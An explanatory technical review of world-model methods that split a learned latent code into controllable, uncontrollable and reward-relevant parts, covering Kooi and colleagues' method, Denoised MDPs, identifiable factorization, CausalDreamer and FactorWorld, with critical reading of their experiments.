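The uncontrollable loss keeps controllable content out of z^u. In the test game Catcher, a paddle moves 3 pixels left or right at every step while a ball falls. If the actions are random, the best prediction made without knowing the action is that the paddle stays where it is, which gives a squared error of 9 each time. The encoder can avoid this error by leaving the paddle out of z^u.

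The controllable loss, by contrast, doesn't keep the ball out of z^c, because a falling ball is as easy to predict with the action as without it. The adversarial loss has to do that. Kooi and colleagues tested it by giving z^c two numbers, although the paddle needs only one. Some information about the ball leaked into z^c without the adversarial loss, but the ball had a negligible effect on z^c once the loss was added.

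### Mazes where the result is visible

The simplest test used four fixed mazes with 119 possible images in total. The code had three numbers, two for z^c and one for z^u, so Kooi and colleagues could plot every code in a single picture. After 50,000 training steps, z^u took a different value for each maze, and z^c gave the agent's position within it. A harder test drew mazes at random from more than 25 million possible layouts, and z^u was a 6 by 6 grid in which a person could recognise the walls.

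The evidence consists of plots, and the researchers chose their training settings by inspecting such plots. The results therefore show that the method can separate the two parts after careful tuning, but not how reliably it does so. The researchers also chose the size of each part to suit the environment. Encoding a position in a maze uses both numbers of z^c and leaves little capacity to encode the walls, so the adversarial loss made almost no difference in the random mazes.

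Kooi and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained an agent to find a key in random mazes. It performed about as well as an agent that trained its own encoder for the task. When the agent with the frozen encoder also planned three steps ahead, it outperformed both agents that didn't plan. The planner predicted only z^c and kept z^u fixed, because the researchers knew that the walls never move. The comparison shows that planning helped, but it doesn't show that separating z^c from z^u helped, because no agent planned with an undivided code.

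### Other ways to use the action

Kooi and colleagues also tried replacing the controllable loss with a network that infers the action from successive codes. The controllable and uncontrollable parts of the code separated less cleanly, and the agent performed poorly. If walls block three of the four directions, all three failed moves leave the agent in the same place, so no network can infer which one the agent tried.

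*CF-JEPA* (2026) combines both ideas. Only the predictor for the controllable part receives the action. Another network infers the action from that part, and a penalty applies if the action can also be inferred from the uncontrollable part. Each predictor receives only its own part of the code, whereas Kooi and colleagues gave the controllable predictor the whole code. In a maze, the controllable part would therefore have to include the walls for its predictor to predict which moves they block.

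*DWM* (2026) divides the predicted change in the code instead of the code itself. An extra branch predicts the change that would happen whatever the agent did, and the method attributes the rest to the agent's action. Parts of the code can still mix what the agent controls with what it does not.

All these methods need actions that are hard to predict from the state. If a skilled Catcher agent always moves the paddle towards the ball, and z^u contains both, its predictor can predict the paddle's movement without receiving the action. The uncontrollable loss then no longer keeps the paddle out of z^u. Kooi and colleagues avoided this by collecting data with random actions. According to a related theoretical condition in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, whether the data determine the effects of actions depends on how much the actions vary for a given state.

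### Denoised MDPs

Wang and colleagues train a world model whose code has three parts:

- x changes with the agent's actions and affects the reward. The next x depends only on the current x and the action.
- y develops on its own. It may affect the reward but not x.
- z may depend on everything else but affects neither the reward nor the other parts.

The reward is r_x + r_y, and the agent uses only x to choose its actions. It can ignore y because its actions affect neither y nor r_y, so the policy that maximises the expected sum of r_x also maximises the expected total reward. This argument fails if the best action depends on y. For example, the reward for driving across a junction depends on the car and the traffic light together, so x must include the light even though the driver can't control it.

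The structure alone doesn't keep irrelevant content out of x, because x could hold the entire scene. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the x that contains the least information, using the loss

L = L_recon + α · (KL_x + β · KL_y + β · KL_z), with 0 < β ≤ 1.

L_recon is the error in rebuilding the observations and rewards, and each KL term penalises information in one part of the code. If β is below 1, the loss penalises information in y and z less than in x, so training pushes the model to move whatever information it can out of x.

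In the most elaborate test, a robot presses a button to turn a television screen green while the television plays videos, the camera shakes and the lights flicker. In the decoded images, x tracked the robot arm, the button, the desk light and the greenness of the screen. The remaining part tracked the video content, camera movement and room lighting. The main experiments used a simpler model with only x and y, so they don't test whether the method can remove things the agent controls that don't affect the reward.

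On simulated robots with videos playing behind them, the method's average return over three tasks was 598, compared with 228 for the undivided world model Dreamer. Without distractions, the method averaged 801 and Dreamer 849, a difference well within the variation between runs. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) later described the method's performance under distraction as moderate and more variable.

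### When are four groups identifiable?

In 2023, Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, gave all four kinds of content their own group and allowed the groups to influence one another over time. They prove that each recovered group is an invertible function of the matching true group under certain assumptions:

- The images and future rewards together determine the state and any other influences on the reward.
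- The way they depend on the state varies enough from one state to another, which rules out purely linear relationships.
- Factors influence one another only from one step to the next, never within a step.

The theorem doesn't cover how a group arranges its contents. A group that holds position and speed may mix them in any reversible way.

The training objective also penalises content in the wrong group. One term is

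I(action; controllable groups) − I(action; uncontrollable groups),

which training maximises, with extra networks to estimate the mutual information. A similar term does the same for reward. On artificial data that met the assumptions, Liu and colleagues computed an R² matrix with groups in place of single parts and factors. Predicting the true groups from the recovered ones gave values between 0.97 and 1.00 on the diagonal and at most 0.25 elsewhere.

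On images, the model sometimes put variables in unexpected groups. When the agent balanced a pole on a cart, the cart's position went into a controllable group but the pole's angle went into an uncontrollable one. Liu and colleagues explain that a push affects the cart immediately and the pole only one step later. In the television task, the greenness of the screen went into a group that supposedly doesn't affect the reward, although the reward measures greenness. They explain that the arm pressing the button already predicts the reward. Wang and colleagues' model had put greenness in x.

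Liu and colleagues also argue, against Wang and colleagues, that an agent needs information about things it cannot control if they affect the reward, such as the weather when driving. In the television task, a policy that used both reward-relevant groups did better than one that used only the controllable group. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Wang and colleagues would also put weather into x if it affected how the car handles.

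### CausalDreamer

Jha and colleagues add the same four groups to a finished world model. The original model has a tokenizer, a network that turns video frames into codes, and a dynamics model that predicts future codes. Jha and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They freeze the tokenizer, which turns each frame into 64 vectors of 64 numbers each, or 4,096 numbers in total.
2. Four small networks, called heads, each read all 4,096 numbers and output a group of 1,024. The two heads for controllable content also receive the previous action.
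3. A decoder Q rebuilds the tokenizer's code v from all four groups, and a reward predictor h reads only the two reward-relevant groups.
4. After training these networks, they freeze the heads and the decoder and train the dynamics model further, so that it predicts the new code.

The heads, Q and h train on the loss

‖Q(z) − v‖² + 0.1 · CE(h(z_R), r),

where z is the new code, z_R its two reward-relevant groups, r the reward and CE the cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. The first term preserves the information in the tokenizer's code. The second encourages the reward-relevant groups to hold what is needed to predict the reward.

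Jha and colleagues tested the model by using it to plan up to 32 steps ahead, with 20 episodes per task. Six of the test tasks were versions of known tasks with a new background, object or maze layout. A score of 0 means the planner did no better than random actions, and 1 means it matched an expert.

| Tasks | Original model | Further training without groups | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 known tasks | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.199 |
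| 6 altered tasks | 0.246 | not reported | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | not reported | −0.055 |

The middle column shows a control model that received the same number of further training steps on the same data but kept the undivided code. Its score suggests that further training alone doesn't explain the improvement on known tasks, although the score is based on only 10 episodes per task. The larger gain on the altered tasks is harder to interpret because there is no control score for them.

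The gains also vary widely between tasks. CausalDreamer did better on six of the ten known tasks, but its average lead would shrink from 0.024 to 0.008 without one of them, turning an object with a robot finger. Among the altered tasks, it did better with the new backgrounds and the new object but worse in all three mazes with new layouts. For both sets of tasks, the average gain is only about one standard error, judging by the variation between tasks. In the new environments, neither model did usefully better than random actions.

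Better planning would be weak evidence of separation, so Jha and colleagues also tested the latent code directly. They ran each of two tasks twice, with the same starting state and actions but a different background. Ideally, the reward-relevant groups would not change.

| Task | Share of change in reward-irrelevant groups | Same share in the tokenizer's code |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | 79% | 44% |
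| Turning an object | 74% | 46% |

The reward-relevant groups in the new code encode much less of the background than the matching halves of the tokenizer's code, but they still account for 21% and 26% of the change. These shares also depend on scale, since a group with larger numbers contributes more to the total change. Dividing each group's change by that group's usual variation would remove this effect.

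### What CausalDreamer's training enforces

Giving the action to only two heads doesn't ensure that their groups hold what the agent controls. The heads encode the current frame, which already shows the result of the previous action. If the agent has just moved a cup, all four heads can see its new position, and any group can store it. In Kooi and colleagues' method, storing the cup in the uncontrollable part would cause prediction errors, but CausalDreamer has no loss that penalizes storing it in the wrong group.

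If each head copied a quarter of the tokenizer's code and ignored the action, the decoder could rebuild that code perfectly. Half of the tokenizer's vectors might also be enough to predict the reward, because each can contain information from the whole frame. The groups would then just be relabeled parts of the tokenizer's code. Training is initially biased toward codes close to the tokenizer's, because the decoder starts by passing its input through unchanged.

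The background test shows that training moved away from this solution when dividing the latent code by relevance to reward, but there is no comparable test for controllability. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions. They also didn't test whether reward-relevant content stays out of the other groups, and no loss penalises such content there.

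The dynamics model doesn't preserve the division either. When it predicts the next code, its prediction for any of the four groups can depend on the action, and its own reward predictor takes all four groups as input. Jha and colleagues suggest restricting both in later work.

To test controllability, a researcher could start the simulator twice from the same state, take a different action each time and compare the resulting codes. Only the controllable groups should differ between the two runs. A second test would keep the agent's movement the same and change only things the agent can't control.

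### Separating the agent's motion from other motion

*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of comparison in training and testing. Its method, FactorWorld, came out in November 2026, a month after CausalDreamer. FactorWorld also adds groups to a frozen encoder, but it divides the code into the fixed scene, the agent and other moving objects, without regard to reward.

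For each scene, the researchers combine four paths of the agent with four paths of the other objects, giving 16 versions. Training penalises changes in the agent group when only the other objects' paths change, and changes in the external group when only the agent's path changes. One penalty applies to the average change and another emphasises the worst cases.

A group that never changed would avoid these penalties, so Shi and colleagues also train each group to predict the true position and movement of its own object. This requires labels, whereas CausalDreamer uses only images, actions and rewards. Their method also needs a simulator that can combine the paths.

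The main score is the average change in a group when the wrong thing moves, divided by the average change when the right thing moves. A perfect group has a score of 0, and a group that responds equally to both has a score of 1. The table gives the scores for one of the two encoders tested, first without FactorWorld's separation and then with it.

| Environment | Agent group | External group |
|---|---|---|
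| MiniGrid (grid game) | 0.51 → 0.13 | 1.21 → 0.15 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.03 → 0.02 | 30.6 → 10.7 |
| CARLA (driving) | 0.14 → 0.09 | 7.4 → 6.5 |

The separation works well in the grid game, but in both driving simulators the external group changes more when the agent's car moves than when the traffic does. In MetaDrive, this may be partly because the view stays centred on the agent's car, so the car's movement shifts everything else in the image.

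Even in the grid game, some information remains in the wrong group. Shi and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the external object from the scene group and the agent's true state. Adding the agent group reduced the probe's error by 13.7%. In the reverse test, adding the external group reduced the error in predicting the agent by only 0.9%. The test is similar to the condition that Almudévar and Ortega proposed for correlated factors.

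FactorWorld raised planning success in the grid game from 78.8% to 82.4%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.6 to 7.8 percentage points. The choice of planner had a much larger effect than the groups. With the original code, a standard search succeeded in 13.6% of episodes, while Shi and colleagues' planner, which builds a map from predicted positions and walls, succeeded in 78.8%. When they replaced the external group's code with one from another episode, success stayed at 82.4%, so the correct external code did not measurably help the planner.

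An earlier experiment by Shi and colleagues in the grid game shows why a more stable code need not improve planning: a planner can consistently choose an action that doesn't lead to the goal. They kept the agent, the goal and 300 candidate plans the same and changed only the external object. With the original code, the planner chose the same first action in 40% of cases. With a code trained to ignore the object, this rose to 90%, yet the planner reached the goal in only 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 10 with the original code. The difference of four episodes could be chance, but the stable code did not visibly help.
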